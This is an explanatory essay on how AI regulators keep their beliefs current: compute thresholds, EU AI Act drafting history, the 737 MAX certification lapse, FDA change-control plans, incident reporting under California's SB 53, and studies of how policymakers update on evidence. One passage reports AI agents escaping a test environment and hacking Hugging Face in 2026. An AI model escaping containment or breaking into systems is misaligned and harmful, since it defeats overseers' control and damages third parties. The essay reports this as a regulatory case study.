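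In California, the Department of Technology must review the compute threshold and recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The Commission can change its threshold quickly but isn't required to. Both rely on companies' own figures, because no government has an independent technical way to check how much compute a developer used.

### A draft that left out general-purpose models

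The AI Act's threshold was a late addition to the Commission's April 2021 draft, which hadn't covered general-purpose models. The draft sorted AI systems by intended purpose, so software that screened job applicants would have been high-risk and most office software would have faced few requirements. But a general-purpose model can screen applicants for one company and summarise insurance policies for another, and its developer may not know about either use.

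The draft did allow for change. The Commission could add uses to the high-risk list, provided they belonged to areas already on it. That would have helped with a new use of AI but not with a new kind of product, so legislators had to amend the draft itself:

- In November 2021 the Council, which represents the member states, circulated a text that mentioned general-purpose AI, mainly to keep it outside the rules.
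- In December 2022 the Council adopted a position that applied some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems.
- In June 2023 the European Parliament added separate duties for the developers of "foundation models".
- In December 2023 the two institutions agreed on duties for all general-purpose models and extra ones for models that pose systemic risks.

The European Commission's draft AI Act described AI incompletely from the start, and ChatGPT later made the gap hard to ignore. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a general-purpose model, ten months before the Commission published the draft, and the Council had begun to discuss such models a year before ChatGPT came out.

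The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the draft. By then, about 30 models met the threshold that only GPT-4 and perhaps one rival had met before.

### The 737 MAX

A regulator can also be wrong about a single product because the product changes during approval. The best-documented case is the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified in March 2017. The software at fault, MCAS, was conventional automation that followed fixed rules, not AI.

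MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, it activated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when sensors detected both a steep angle to the airflow and a high g-force. It could tilt the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, after test flights had shown a handling problem at low speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

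After that, one faulty angle sensor could set MCAS off again and again. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The official inquiries explain why parts of the FAA were still relying on the earlier design. In June 2020, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided what training pilots needed told the inspector general that they had not known. The training officials had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual because they believed pilots would almost never encounter it.

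The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, had reached a similar view in October 2019. It found that information about MCAS had gone in fragments to separate groups, which made its full effect hard to recognise. Part of the blame lies with Boeing, which admitted in a settlement in January 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials. (A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.)

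News of a change has to reach the person at the regulator whose decision depends on it. Since December 2020, US law has required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any design change that would materially alter the safety-critical information they have already submitted. An equivalent rule for AI would have to cover much more, because an AI provider can change its product at any time after approval.

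### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators had to deal with this earlier than most, because some developers of diagnostic software want to retrain it regularly. In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In its guidance for AI, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the agency asks for three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make the approved changes without applying again.

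With such a plan, the FDA approves a range of versions instead of one, and knows in advance which test each must pass. The choice of test determines which problems the FDA can still miss. Suppose the hospital's readmission classifier were a medical device, and its plan allowed any retrained version that was at least 95% accurate. Version 4 would pass at 98%, although its errors on patients aged 75 and over had risen from 4 in 400 to 20 in 400. Also requiring an error rate below 2% in this group would have stopped it. A plan for changing the software also won't reveal changes in the patients unless the manufacturer has to keep measuring results on the wards.

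The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, requiring a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. However, the provider has to recognise that a change is substantial, and a series of small changes may never seem so. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Anyone who relies on this safeguard should therefore check which date applies.

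For general-purpose models, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest a test, again based on compute, for when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. The company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵. A new system prompt or a looser safety filter needs no training, so neither counts under this test, however much it changes the model's behaviour.

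Abraham and Bucknall argue that governance frameworks often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without making clear when a provider must disclose or retest. They propose three triggers: a change in the system's capabilities, a drift in its behavior, and a change to one of its components. Drift is the most useful trigger for keeping beliefs current, because detecting it doesn't require knowing which part the provider altered. But someone has to measure it, and no provider lets outsiders match the model it serves to its published evaluation, so Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for people who test models in the public interest.

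### Reports of incidents

Regulators can learn from incident reports about failures that nobody expected, while change rules direct their attention to differences that a provider expects to matter. The Governor of California (2025) announced that SB 53 would let companies and the public report potential critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws that cover incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

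The first big test of California's system went badly. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider this serious enough to require reporting under SB 53. The law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, which probably explains the decision. Legislators had pictured a dangerous AI failure as one that physically hurts people, but in this case the agents broke into a computer system.

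The state learned about the hack from the news anyway, but it might never have heard about a similar failure that drew less attention. The incident changed some positions. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November a state report recommended wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout a model's development and use (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The existing reporting threshold remains until legislators change it. Wider reporting would inform regulators of more near misses but still wouldn't give them a failure rate.

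Another argument for these laws is that they produce evidence that can help improve later ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma in which acting early may lock in bad policy and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. It presents SB 53 as a way out, because the law makes companies disclose what they know while leaving the state free to choose its next step. This approach works only if officials revise their views in response to what companies disclose.

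### How officials respond to evidence

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville tested how policymakers, development workers and researchers respond to new evidence, though not about AI. Many of the participants were attending workshops at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Each participant estimated the effect of a programme, such as cash payments to poor families, saw the results of a study, and then estimated the effect again.

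Vivalt and Coville found two biases. People changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news, and they paid too little attention to how precise the study was. In a simple case, the correct new estimate is:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (study result − old estimate), where w = s₀² / (s₀² + s²)

Here s₀ measures how uncertain the person was beforehand, and s measures how uncertain the study's estimate is. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, with an s₀ of 2, and a study finds 6 points. The official's estimate should rise to 5.2 if the study is precise, with an s of 1, but only to 2.8 if it is imprecise, with an s of 4. Someone who ignores precision will revise their estimate by about the same amount in both cases.

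If the same biases affect officials who oversee AI, a provider's report of higher accuracy will change their beliefs more than a report of new errors, and they will give a test on 25 cases almost as much weight as a test on 2,500. A summary for regulators could counter the second bias by giving a range instead of a single score, but whether that is enough would need to be tested.

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy. Some emails emphasised expert information and others told a story. The researchers measured whether legislators followed the links or showed interest in a webinar. Stories engaged legislators about as well as expert information did, even on such a technical subject.

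This is good evidence about how to get legislators to look at material on AI, but not about whether they learn anything from it. A legislator may click on a story about a wrongful arrest and come away overestimating how often face recognition fails, or open a report because it supports what they already think. To measure learning, the researchers would have had to ask legislators for estimates before and after, as Vivalt and Coville did.

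No published study seems to have combined the two by measuring what regulators believe about a particular AI system before and after a briefing. An agency could do this quite easily. It could ask its staff how many of the ten most capable models released this year crossed its compute threshold, how many of 100 specified test cases a given model would pass, and which of several recent changes the provider had to report. It could then brief a random half of them and ask everyone again a month later. Small agencies may have too few staff for a clear result, so several could run the same test together.

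The test should also include a decision, such as choosing which three of ten models to examine first. Officials who have learned that compute is a poor guide may still pick the three largest, because the law they work under requires them to start there.
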